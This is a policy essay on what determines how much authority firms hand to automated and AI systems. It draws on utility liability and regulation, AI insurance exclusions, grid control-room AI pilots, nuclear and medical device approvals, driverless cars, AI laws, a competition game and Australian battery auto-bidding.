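| Firm's yearly gain (rB − C) | $0.5 million | $8 million | $8 million |
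| Firm's loss in a failure (l·L) | $500 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Highest risk the firm tolerates (p*) | 0.1% a year | 20% a year | 20% a year |
| Highest risk worth taking overall | 0.45% a year | 18% a year | 0.45% a year |

The software firm tolerates 200 times as much risk as the utility, a factor of 12.5 from its smaller loss multiplied by a factor of 16 from its larger gain. If a failure cost the software firm $500 million, as it would the utility, the firm would still accept a 1.6% risk of failure each year. The utility in this example is too cautious, because it rejects some automation that would be worth the risk overall.

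In the third case, the firm tolerates the same risk of failure as the ordinary software firm, although a failure does forty times as much damage. At its limit of a 20% annual chance of failure, the expected damage is $400 million a year, for a net saving of $9 million. A firm with only $40 million in assets could be in this position without any special legal protection, because it cannot pay more than 2% of a $2 billion loss.

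The utility's result is sensitive to r, the share of the saving that shareholders keep. If they keep 10% instead of 15%, the gain disappears and the utility tolerates no added risk. If they keep 26%, it tolerates roughly three times as much added risk as at 15%.

### What a blackout costs the utility

The utility in the table bears a quarter of the loss, which is probably far more than a real utility would bear for an ordinary blackout. A utility's tariff, the schedule of prices and terms that it files with its regulator, often limits what customers can claim. According to the Maryland Public Service Commission's *Power Outages* page, most tariffs limit liability for outages unless the utility caused them by "willful default or neglect". The tariff of PJM, which runs a large regional grid in the eastern United States, allows claims only for direct damages from gross negligence or intentional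 misconduct (quoted in a comparison by Ontario's grid operator, IESO, 2021). A software error would probably count as neither if the utility had tested the software with ordinary care.

Courts have generally upheld these limits. After the 1977 New York blackout, a trial court held Consolidated Edison liable for ordinary negligence, despite a tariff that allowed claims only for gross negligence. On appeal, the court in *Lee v. Consolidated Edison Co. of New York* called such limits "an inherent part of the ratemaking process". The reasoning is that the regulator sets the price and the liability together, so customers who could sue for every outage would have to pay more for electricity. In Massachusetts, the trial judge in *Maryland Casualty Co. v. NSTAR* decided that an approved tariff could limit liability even for gross negligence, which a private contract could not.

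If these limits cut the utility's share of the loss from 25% to 0.25%, it would bear $5 million of a $2 billion blackout. Under the rule, it would then accept a 10% chance of such a blackout each year. Large blackouts are far rarer than that, so either something other than damages restrains utilities, or they gain so little from automating that they never weigh the risk.

Damages matter more when people outside the customer relationship get hurt. The Colorado Supreme Court held in *Pub. Serv. Co. of Colo. v. Outdoor Design Landscaping LLC* (2026) that the state regulator had no power to limit a utility's liability towards people who were not its customers. The case concerned a contractor who was hanging Christmas lights in a tree close to a high-voltage line. The tree had apparently become electrified, and he fell and was paralysed. The court relied on an Indiana case about a road crash at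 a junction where the traffic signals had lost power, so a blackout can also lead to such claims. But states differ on who counts as an outsider. The Texas Supreme Court let a gas utility's tariff bar claims by a customer's houseguests.

A utility's liability also depends on the type of harm. According to Butler's *Short Circuit*, a law firm note, a business in North Carolina can sue over spoiled stock or damaged equipment, but usually not over the profit it lost by closing for a day. Automation that might start a fire or electrocute a repair crew therefore exposes a utility to much larger claims than automation that might only cut off the power. If damages were the only consideration, utilities should have been quicker to automate decisions whose worst result is a blackout, but the history of grid controls does not clearly show this pattern. Crew safety may still help explain why people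 remain involved in switching for repairs.

### Regulators, reputation and professional norms

Regulators are a more plausible restraint, though their fines are often small. *Reliance and Reliability* (Payne 2025) reports that a Maine law promoted as a way to hold utilities accountable caps penalties at $1 million a year. In Arizona, an appeals court ruled that the state commission could not cut a utility's profits over poor customer service. When New York considered making utilities reimburse customers for outages, Consolidated Edison asked to recover the money through its prices, so customers as a group would have paid for their own compensation. British utilities, by contrast, pay customers whenever the utilities miss their performance standards.

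Courts sometimes deliberately leave the matter to regulators. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, cut off power in dangerous weather to keep its lines from starting wildfires. Customers sued, arguing that the cuts were necessary only because the company had neglected its network. They sought as much as $2.5 billion, according to Courthouse News' *PG&E ducks negligence suit over wildfire prevention shutoffs*. The California Supreme Court's ruling in *Gantner v. PG&E Corp* (2023) barred the suit because it would have interfered with the state commission's supervision. That gives the commission a good deal of influence over how a utility treats risk, even when it imposes no fine. It can question a utility's decisions before and after an accident, and it will decide the utility's next rate case.

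PG&E is also the main exception to the rule that utilities pay little for their failures. Its equipment contributed to several deadly wildfires, including one in 2018 that killed at least 85 people, and the company went through bankruptcy. Executives at other utilities would have noticed, but PG&E's losses came mainly from the fires rather than from customers' claims over lost power.

A software company with a bad reputation can lose customers to competitors. Customers of a monopoly utility can't switch to another set of wires when they lose power, but they can complain to politicians. The 1965 blackout affected 30 million customers, and Cohn and colleagues describe how elected officials and regulators then debated whether utilities should keep connecting their networks. An accident that leads officials to question the industry's whole plan for growth harms utilities far more than the damages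 a court might award.

Professional norms are the hardest to measure. Engineers told Cohn and colleagues that much of their work was a response to blackouts, which suggests that they took preventing the next one seriously. Payne, however, argues that utilities have had only a limited incentive to provide reliable service, and notes that US customers lose power for longer each year than those in other industrialised countries. Both accounts could be right, since most outages begin in local distribution networks, while the engineers worked mainly on the larger system.

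None of this evidence isolates the effect of any single restraint, but it makes damages owed to customers an unlikely reason for utilities to have kept operators in charge. Utilities were probably more worried about political trouble and an unfriendly regulator.

### Why utilities kept their analog computers

Utilities had sound engineering reasons for switching slowly from analog to digital computers, though the delay can easily look like institutional reluctance. *Transitions From Analog to Digital Computing in Electric Power Systems* (Cohn, 2015) examines why power companies kept using analog machines for years after the Second World War for "economy loading", an older term for economic dispatch. An analog computer represents a problem physically. For example, the network analyzers that utilities used from the 1930s were scale models of a power network, built from electrical components,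 on which engineers could test different combinations of supply and demand.

Cohn's later history, written with Molzahn and Dhople, gives another reason besides the limits of early digital computers, which is that the analog machines already worked and engineers understood them. In one mid-century debate, a defender of the network analyzer said it had "a very decided psychological advantage" because it looked so much like the real power system. The engineer he was answering suspected that 18 years of using the analyzer had shaped how his colleagues thought about the problem.

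Avoiding a slow computer with too little memory is good engineering. The case for familiarity is more mixed. An engineer who can picture the network may notice an absurd result, but may also reject a better method because it is unfamiliar. Göran Andersson, one of the interviewees, recalled having trouble persuading other engineers to use his method for calculating how close a grid was to voltage collapse. They adopted it after the Swedish blackout of 1983.

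The speed of the change suggests that the technical limits mattered most. Once William Tinney's method let digital computers solve large networks, the hardware simulators disappeared "within two years", according to the engineer Fernando Alvarado. That is one person's memory, and the full changeover took until the mid-1980s. Still, state commissions were setting prices from costs both before and after Tinney's method appeared, so if those incentives had been the main obstacle, a better algorithm would not have made much difference.

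These machines mostly gave engineers answers to use in their own decisions, so the episode is evidence about replacing equipment more than about delegating authority. The same is true of protective relays. PAC World, a trade magazine, reports that George Rockefeller, an engineer at the equipment maker Westinghouse, conceived a digital relay system in 1967, and that the older relay technologies were becoming obsolete by 1990. Owners have little reason to replace a relay that still works, so long-lived equipment can easily add years to such a change. But the older relays already acted without waiting for a person, so the slow move to digital ones did not delay the delegation of authority.

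Rockefeller developed his idea in an after-hours master's programme and pressed his managers for money to test it. It makes sense that a manufacturer would pay, since it could sell the result to many utilities. A utility that funded the same research would pass most of its savings to customers at the next rate case, and might not sell what it developed. Anjan Bose, another of Cohn's interviewees, recalled that power companies in Tinney's day gave their software away. This made each advance cheaper for other utilities but left little financial reward for the one that produced it.

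### The same terms for firms using AI

Utilities differ most clearly from most firms using frontier AI in how much of the saving they keep. No commission lowers a software company's prices when an agent cuts its costs, so the company keeps the saving until competition or its customers force it to share. A utility that uses the same agent in its billing department is still subject to rate cases. A contractor whose client reimburses its costs is in a similar position, because lower costs mean lower payments. The incentive to automate therefore depends on how a firm earns its money, and the same AI model could gain authority quickly in one company and slowly in another.

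Delegating authority to AI may also save more time than automating a utility. A grid operator has to be on shift for emergencies even if the switching is automatic, but someone supervising a coding agent may face approval requests all day, and removing those requests frees their time immediately.

Software companies commonly limit their liability to customers by contract, much as utilities do by tariff. The practice is older than utility regulation. The Texas Supreme Court's opinion in *HL&P v. Auchan* traces it to an 1894 case in which a telegraph company had limited its liability for garbled messages without any regulator's approval. But a contract usually can't protect a company from claims by people outside the contract, and under the Massachusetts ruling it protects less than an approved tariff even against customers. If the risk of paying damages slowed delegation, AI companies would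 have more reason to hesitate than utilities did.

In 2025 California passed AB 316, which stops defendants from arguing that they aren't responsible for a harm because an AI system caused it autonomously. A company there therefore can't reduce its share of the loss merely by removing the person who approved each action. The injured party still has to prove the rest of the case, which may be difficult if different companies supplied the model, the tools and the instructions.

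Insurance affects the same term. Suppose the software firm in the table has a policy that pays $30 million of its $40 million loss. If the premium takes no account of AI, the policy subsidises delegation, because the firm has only $10 million at stake and will tolerate a risk of 80% a year instead of 20%. If the insurer charges for the exact risk, the premium rises with p and the limit returns to 20%.

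Until recently, most insurance policies didn't mention AI, and the law firm Fenwick says these older policies covered AI losses implicitly. Insurers are now making the terms explicit, more often by excluding AI than by covering it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability policies. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and some other harms that arise from generative AI. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) reports that the insurer Berkley has its own exclusion, which it labels "absolute".

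It is too early to know how much this will change. In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that insurers were still deciding how broad to make their exclusions, and that it might not be clear how widely the exclusions were used until policies came up for renewal. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard exclusion, said insurers were very interested, but that they are interested in any new form.

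General liability policies may also be a poor measure of the effect on coding agents, because an agent is more likely to delete data or release faulty code than to injure someone. Companies usually insure against data loss and faulty code with cyber or professional policies. Jones Day notes that cyber and property policies may still cover some business interruption involving AI.

The standard liability exclusion for generative AI may do little to discourage delegation in particular. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a notice from Big I, an association of insurance agents, the exclusion defines generative AI by what a model can produce, including text and code. The definition does not mention whether a person approved the output, so a company that reviews every action could lose coverage along with one that reviews none. The exclusion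 would then give the company a reason to use less AI but no reason to keep the approval step.

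## Sectors where a regulator or operator can refuse permission

A firm that would profit from letting a system act on its own may still need permission from a regulator or operator. That body seldom shares the profit but often has to answer for the decision if the system causes an accident, so it has good reason to ask for a lot of evidence. If it refuses or takes a long time to decide, a person continues to approve each action.

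Utilities in North America must submit a remedial action scheme, which carries out a pre-planned response to a failure, for review before putting it into service. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, covers these schemes in standard PRC-012-2. The owner sends the design to the reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wide region and normally has four months to review the design. The owner must explain what triggers the scheme, what it does, and what would happen if it operated at the wrong moment or one of its parts failed. If the coordinator finds a reliability problem, the owner must fix it before the scheme can enter service. Changing how an existing scheme works requires another review.

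### Why a changing model is hard to approve

Engineers can review a remedial action scheme because it has a limited list of triggers and responses. A language model accepts any text and can answer in countless ways, so no list of tests covers everything it might do. Reviewers can instead measure how often it makes a serious error.

Suppose that each decision carries the same independent chance p of a serious error. The chance of seeing n decisions in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below p, a tester needs a run long enough to push that chance under 5%, which works out at roughly

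n = 3 / p

Showing that a system makes fewer than one serious error in 10,000 decisions therefore takes about 30,000 decisions with no serious error. A system that made one decision every 15 minutes would need 312 days. If its developer replaced the model after six months, it would have made only about 17,500 decisions, enough to show an error rate below 1 in 5,800. Testing would then start over unless someone could show that the new model behaved like the old one.

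Most of those decisions would also be made on ordinary days, while a gatekeeper worries mainly about rare emergencies. A simulator can produce thousands of emergencies, but Sweden's engineers learned in 1983 that a simulation can be wrong about the conditions that cause a blackout.

A utility can avoid some of this by approving one version of a model and keeping it. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports on a 2026 panel of engineers who had deployed language models for grid operators. The panel said the models do not learn from the live grid, because being able to validate a system and reproduce its results matters too much in a control room. Some of the tools can also use open-weight models, whose files the utility can keep on its own computers, so no outside company can change them. But an approved model falls further behind the newest ones every few months.

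### AI in grid control rooms

*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes several AI projects at PJM, the eastern US grid operator, that ended for reasons unrelated to permission. One model forecast the flows of power between PJM and its neighbours well enough for the team to plan its routine use. PJM dropped it because the team members were volunteers with other jobs and nobody had time to maintain it. Another project could show a storm disturbing electricity demand as it crossed the region, but gave operators no guidance on how to respond.

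Two other trials came closer to the question of authority, one of them at PJM. Staff there read requests for equipment outages to find out whether new equipment is about to be energised. The work is slow and they make mistakes. A machine-learning model could sort the requests, but each company wrote them differently, so each company's text needed separate preparation. PJM decided to keep relying on human judgement.

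The other trial concerned manual load shedding, which means cutting off customers on an operator's orders. During a violent windstorm in 2022, PJM ordered a utility in its region to cut demand before overloads could spread. PJM's tools were designed for one possible failure and one overloaded element at a time, but that day its operators had to consider 16 transmission outages and 10 possible further failures. Researchers later developed a method that calculates the smallest sufficient cut and uses machine learning to suggest which local circuits to disconnect. The method passed its tests, but Walter and colleagues report that participants in an internal discussion concluded that an operator would still have to verify each plan before PJM sent it out.

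This last case is the only one in which doubts about authority clearly persisted after a successful test. In the others, the organisation lacked enough staff, clean data or uses for the tool's answers, which would have stopped a purely advisory tool too.

PJM also has software that looks for ways to reroute power by opening or closing circuit breakers. According to PJM (2026), it runs every 15 minutes, checks each option and recommends actions, and PJM and the owners of the lines alone decide whether to carry them out. PJM doesn't describe this software as AI, so distrust of learned models can't explain why it only advises. MONTCO.Today's *PJM Turns to AI to Fast-Track Power Projects Amid Growing Demand* (2026) covers PJM's use of AI to speed up applications from new power plants, which is planning work and involves no control over equipment.

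In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT uses machine learning to forecast how much energy batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. Staff use the forecasts to find and analyse problems in the market, according to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). ERCOT was also developing a tool to detect wrong prices, because its existing rules had missed some errors for over six months. It listed language models only as a possibility, for example to recommend load shedding in an emergency. The paper attributes the slow adoption of AI partly to the difficulty of explaining a model's results. It also mentions scattered data, staff with little training in machine learning, and NERC security standards that restrict the use of cloud computing.

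The most advanced use of language models is at California's grid operator, CAISO. It began with a pilot in which a model helped to check requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, presented the model as a prototype that still had to meet its performance targets. By the time of the 2026 panel it was in production, according to Khuhro, an executive at the firm that built it with CAISO. Several agents divide the work. Every night they analyse the next day's requests, more than 500 of them, in under eight minutes in total. Reviewing a day's requests takes analysts about 40 hours. The agents also monitor critical outages and raise alerts as conditions change.

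The vendor calls some of these agents autonomous, but they only analyse, monitor and advise without being asked, and human reviewers keep the final say on every request. Khuhro's article is good evidence that CAISO uses the tool. However, it gives the tool's speed but no error rate, and it comes from a company with a product to sell, so it is poor evidence of how well the tool works.

Other projects also only advise operators. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body, offers a tool that summarises and ranks alarms for operators and answers their questions about the network, and it invites anyone to test the tool (EPRI, 2026). NREL, a national laboratory, describes its eGridGPT as the first research effort to apply generative AI in a grid control room, and gives it the role of supporting the operator. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) shows an alarm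 tool from the same line of work that runs on local computers.

| Use | Status | Step on the scale of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Battery and large-customer forecasts, ERCOT | In use, 2025 | Advises |
| Detection of wrong market prices, ERCOT | In development, 2025 | Advises |
| Rerouting software, PJM (not described as AI) | In use, 2026 | Advises |
| Load-shedding plans, PJM | Tested, not adopted by 2024 | Would act after approval at most |
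| Review of maintenance requests, CAISO | In production, 2026, according to its vendor | Advises |
| Alarm summaries, EPRI | Open for testing, 2026 | Advises |

In most of these cases, the system operator decides whether to give permission. No regulator stopped PJM from issuing load-shedding plans automatically. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) find no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector and expect standards to lag behind adoption in their Idaho National Laboratory review, *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*. They advise that functions with severe consequences, such as autonomous protection, may need a fallback and manual control, while customer energy reports can be more automated.

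Regulators are only beginning to learn how utilities use AI. In September 2026, Utility Dive (2026) reported that New York's Public Service Commission had ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses because the real extent "remains unclear". The same month, Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, said it would use AI agents to carry out multi-step processes autonomously, but declined to name the processes. Its finance chief said that people would remain responsible for accountability and risk management, and the tools she described were for forecasting and financial planning. However, outsiders cannot check how much authority the utility has given the agents.

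### Is there a learned model in the loop?

A learned model could control grid equipment without an operator's approval in several places outside the North American control rooms. The best candidate in a transmission control centre is a prototype in China. Ruisheng Diao, Di Shi and colleagues reported in 2020 that they had installed it at the control centre of State Grid's company in Jiangsu province. The software learned by trial and error in a simulator, a method called reinforcement learning, to choose settings that would keep voltages within limits and reduce losses. It exchanged data with the energy management system every five minutes. But the published results come from tests on recorded snapshots of the grid, and they don't show that the software's commands reached equipment without an operator's approval.

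Local distribution grids have many closed-loop controls, but the well-known ones don't use machine learning. In Chattanooga, Tennessee, automatic switches find a damaged section of line, isolate it and restore power to customers on either side before a dispatcher could react. The switches follow programmed logic that engineers can inspect.

Batteries that trade in electricity markets offer a stronger case. Tesla's Autobidder software forecasts prices, submits bids and operates the battery without a trader approving each bid, and it has run the large Hornsdale battery in South Australia. Tesla says the software uses both machine learning and conventional optimisation. So learned forecasts influence when real equipment charges and discharges, although Tesla's description doesn't show how much of the final choice is learned. The battery's owner keeps the trading profit and can itself authorise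 the software to trade. The market operator still decides which bids to accept and can limit the battery's output to protect the network, so it doesn't need to trust the software.

Data centres may become another case. PJM and EPRI are taking part in demonstrations of Emerald AI software that slows or postpones computing work when the grid is short of power. An Emerald AI executive told Utility Dive that utilities "retain full dispatch authority" and that both sides agree in advance on the size, notice and duration of each cut in power use. The data centre can respond within those limits without a grid operator approving each change to its computers.

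These cases suggest that learned software gains authority more easily over equipment at the edge of the grid, where the equipment's owner bears most of the consequences of a bad decision, than over the shared network. But the evidence is thin, because several of the accounts come from vendors and a utility that had put a learned model in charge of local voltage control would have little reason to announce it.

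### Nuclear plants

In nuclear power, a strong gatekeeper can delay a change for a long time even when the change takes no authority from people. Reactors have had automatic shutdown systems from the beginning. If sensors detect a dangerous condition, the system inserts the control rods without any action by the operator. In older plants, analog circuits trigger the shutdown, and the dispute has been over whether to let software do it instead.

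Regulators worry mainly about common-cause failure. A plant has several copies of its protection equipment so that it stays protected if one fails. Copies of an analog device tend to wear out at different times, but copies of a program contain the same mistakes and could all fail in the same situation. The owner can address this by spending money either to show that the program is simple enough to verify or to add a backup of a different design.

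At the end of the 1980s Canada's regulator held up the licence for the Darlington plant in Ontario over its computerised shutdown systems. Reviewers had to compare the code with mathematical tables of what it was supposed to do before the regulator would let the reactor start. In 1996 new reactors with digital protection and control began supplying power in France and Japan. Oconee, in South Carolina, was the first US plant to replace its analog reactor protection with a fully digital system. Its owner, Duke Energy, applied in 2005, withdrew the application and applied again in 2008. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved it in January 2010, and the first of the three reactors restarted with the new system in 2011.

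Oconee got permission about 14 years after the French and Japanese plants began operating, and six years passed between its first application and the restart. The regulator does not explain the whole gap. A new plant needs a control system anyway, while an old one has to shut down to replace equipment that still works, and a regulated utility gains little by hurrying. But the uncertainty of the review probably discouraged other owners from applying at all, an effect that the length of any one case doesn't show.

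Regulators took years to approve the software in a reactor protection system, even though it only compares a few dozen measurements with fixed limits. A language model would do far worse under such a review.

### Medical devices that diagnose without a clinician

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI. Nearly all of them mark, measure or prioritise something for a clinician, who then decides. One exception is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018 to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness.

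An assistant in a primary care office photographs the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or returning for another test in a year. No clinician has to interpret the images. This counts as "acts within limits" on the scale of authority, although the software can only refer patients, and treatment still depends on a specialist.

The evidence came from a trial of 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues published the results in 2018. The software correctly identified 87% of the patients who had more than mild disease and 91% of those who didn't. The developers and the FDA had agreed before the trial on minimums of 85% and 82.5%.

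The regulator accepted a system that missed about one in eight of the patients with diabetic eye disease it was meant to find. This was reasonable because many people with diabetes skip their eye examinations, the disease usually develops slowly, and a patient whom the software misses should be tested again a year later. A grid operator that cuts power to the wrong district has no similar chance to catch the mistake before it does harm. The proof a regulator or operator demands depends on how much harm an error would do and how well people do the job now, so approval in one sector is weak evidence of what another will require.

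The company also took responsibility for the software's diagnostic errors and carried malpractice insurance for them. That removed an obvious reason for doctors to refuse, since they would otherwise have had to answer for a decision they hadn't made.

Use nevertheless grew slowly. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) counted about 15,000 claims for automated retinopathy tests up to mid-2023, in a country where more than 30 million people have diabetes. The count includes only tests billed under a code that insurers had had since 2021, but the FDA had given its permission in 2018. Clinics had to buy a camera, train someone to use it and find out whether insurers would pay, which are the kinds of delay Narayanan and Kapoor expect from diffusion.

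The FDA has also partly solved the problem of changing software. Under guidance it completed in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan describing future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This works for retraining a retinopathy model on more photographs. Such a plan would be hard to write for a general-purpose model, because its developer often can't predict what the next version will do differently.

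### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have more authority than any of these systems, because they continuously make decisions that can kill people, with no one in the driver's seat to approve them. A car from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, does the driving itself, though it can request advice from a remote employee in a confusing situation.

In California, a driverless taxi service needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test or operate cars without a driver, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry paying passengers in them. Waymo received the first permit for driverless tests in October 2018. In August 2023 the commission allowed Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

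On 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It found the cars unsafe for public use and said the company had misrepresented their safety. The DMV also said Cruise had not at first shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business.

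Waymo kept its permits because the DMV had withdrawn authority from one company, not from the technology. Waymo gave about 10,000 rides a week in the spring of 2023 and reported more than 400,000 a week in six US metropolitan areas in February 2026.

Growth was rapid once regulators gave permission, but they caused only part of the delay before it. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the general public in Arizona until October 2020, even though Arizona did not require a permit like California's. Waymo waited those eleven or so years mostly because it judged that the cars weren't ready. San Francisco's full paid service came almost three years after Arizona's, partly because its streets are harder to drive. Waymo did not begin driverless trips there, even for its own employees, until 2022.

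Regulators may still have influenced those eleven years indirectly. A company that knows a regulator can suspend its permits has more reason to wait until its cars are safe, and Waymo had seen the reaction in 2018 when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. No record shows how soon Waymo would have removed its drivers if nobody could have stopped it afterwards.

Approval also leads to faster growth when one decision covers many copies and the company that receives it can deploy them itself. Once California had allowed Waymo's service, the company could add cars with the same software without having each one examined. At Oconee, Duke had to shut down each reactor in turn to install equipment, and another plant's owner would have needed its own licence amendment. IDx-DR was approved for the whole country, but its maker had to persuade one clinic after another to use it, whereas Waymo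 owned its cars and collected the fares.

Some of Waymo's expansion also took place where regulators had little or no power to refuse permission. Texas let companies operate driverless cars without a state permit until lawmakers passed a requirement in 2025. Waymo's service there had already started by then, so a sector that requires no permission today may require it later.

### Which AI laws limit delegation?

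A company that wants a general-purpose AI agent to act unattended usually doesn't need a regulator's permission. Most new AI laws place duties on model developers. In the few that affect customers, the duties depend on what the customer uses the model for.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general permission requirement. It classifies certain uses as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, and safety components in the supply of electricity. The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can supervise it, ignore its output and stop it. An organisation that uses one must monitor it, keep its logs and assign competent people to supervise it. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their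 own safety rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Even when the duties apply, they will rarely require approval of each action. A supervisor who can stop the system satisfies the general rule on human oversight, so the rule allows "acts unless stopped" and often "acts within limits". But for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the Act normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An agent that writes and releases ordinary software is not on the high-risk list.

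The General Data Protection Regulation, an older European law, is stricter about some decisions. Since 2018 it has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them, with exceptions such as when the person has given explicit consent. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A company therefore can't always avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

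Some US states have similar rules. Since January 2025, California has let health insurers refuse care as medically unnecessary only if a licensed physician or other qualified clinician, not an algorithm, makes the decision. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions on their own. Both laws directly prevent customers from delegating this authority to AI, however reliable the model is.

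The better-known state laws on frontier AI instead regulate developers. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). These laws could delay a model's release or change its safeguards, as developers' own pauses in training can, but they don't require customers to keep an approval step once the model is on sale.

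The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has even less bearing on customers, because it is voluntary and concerns how the technology companies govern themselves. Six companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

AI developers can also restrict what their customers delegate. OpenAI's usage policies, as of October 2025, prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as critical infrastructure, employment, credit, insurance and medicine. On paper, this limits delegation more broadly than most of the laws do. But a developer has no inspectors in its customers' offices and earns more when they use its models more. A utility's reliability coordinator reviews a scheme before it can operate,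 whereas a company that breaks OpenAI's terms can start at once and risks losing its account if OpenAI notices.

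## How competition changes the decision to delegate

A firm that needs nobody's permission to delegate can still keep a person approving each action. The decision rule for a single firm compared the savings from removing that person with the expected losses from accidents. A firm with rivals must also count the business it may lose to one that drops its approval step. Monopoly utilities never faced that loss. If firms delegate because they fear losing business, the utilities' history is a poor guide to industries with strong competition.

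### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms sell the same service, and each can either keep per-action approval or delegate. If only one delegates, it works faster and takes business worth 3 from the other. If both delegate, these gains cancel. Each firm that delegates also bears its own expected accident cost, c. Each cell shows firm A's gain first, then firm B's.

| | B keeps approval | B delegates |
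|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 0, 0 | −3, 3 − c |
| A delegates | 3 − c, −3 | −c, −c |

If firm B keeps approval, delegating earns firm A 3 − c instead of 0. If B delegates, delegating earns A −c instead of −3. So whenever c is less than 3, A does better by delegating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. With c = 1, both firms delegate and end at −1, although both would have had 0 if they had both kept approval. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when both firms understand the risk.

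If c rises above 3, both firms keep approval. But c includes only the harm that the firm pays for. If the expected damage from accidents is 10 and the firm pays a tenth of it, c is 1 and both firms delegate. If courts made firms pay half, c would be 5 and neither firm would delegate.

A common rule can have the same effect. With c at 1, a fine of more than 2 for delegating would deter both firms if it applied to both. If it applied only to A, B would delegate and take A's business. Customers could also stop the race by paying a premium of more than 2 to a firm that keeps approval, but they would need to know which firm does, and they can't see approval happen.

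Firms that compete for years might hold back from delegating. Suppose each firm keeps approval until the other delegates, and then delegates for good. A firm that delegates first gains 2 once and loses 1 in every later period. It is therefore better off keeping approval if it values each period at least two thirds as much as the one before, and if it can see whether its rival has delegated.

The game's least realistic assumption is that a firm gains nothing from delegating except business taken from its rival. Suppose delegating also saves a firm s, whatever its rival does. A firm with a rival then delegates when c is less than s + 3, while a firm without one delegates when c is less than s. Competition therefore changes the decision only when c is between s and s + 3. If s is 2 and c is 1, firms delegate with or without a rival and are better off. If s is 2 and c is 4, firms delegate only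 if they have rivals, and each ends at −2.

Early delegation by competitive firms is therefore not enough to show that competition caused it. The firms may have delegated early because the saving was large, in which case a monopoly that kept the same saving would have done so too.

### Bidding software for Australian batteries

In Australia's National Electricity Market, owners of power plants and batteries offer electricity at up to ten prices for each five-minute interval. The market operator accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets demand. Owners can revise an offer, or "rebid", until shortly before the interval begins.

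The Australian Energy Regulator's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) attributes the "vast majority" of rebids by batteries and renewable plants to auto-bidding. The regulator uses that term when an algorithm sets at least one part of a bid with little or no human intervention, so this majority includes bids in which a person chose the rest. Modo Energy (2025) counted 30,000 energy bids a day in 2025, up from 5,000 in 2021, and found that batteries drove much of the increase. The software's decisions also affect the market price. Batteries set that price in 32% of intervals in the first quarter of 2026, more than any other technology, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Australia’s battery storage fleet triples daily load-shifting as 4.4GW comes online*.

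Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) explains how traders and software share the work in Mosaic, the bidding system that the company sells:

1. The owner's traders choose the price bands, the range of prices the software may use, the battery's physical limits and how much risk to take.
2. The software forecasts prices, partly with machine learning, and plans when to charge and discharge within those limits.
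3. It reads the battery's condition and sends a new bid when the plan or the available capacity changes, as often as every five minutes.
4. Traders, at least one of whom is on shift at any hour, can add restrictions or write a bid by hand.

This is "acts within limits" on the ladder of authority. Tesla's Autobidder likewise works within preferences that the owner sets, according to Tesla's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026). Neoen, a battery owner, told the regulator in its own submission that many bids combine automated processes and human input. Fluence and Neoen both opposed a proposal to label automated bids, so they had a reason to emphasise the human input.

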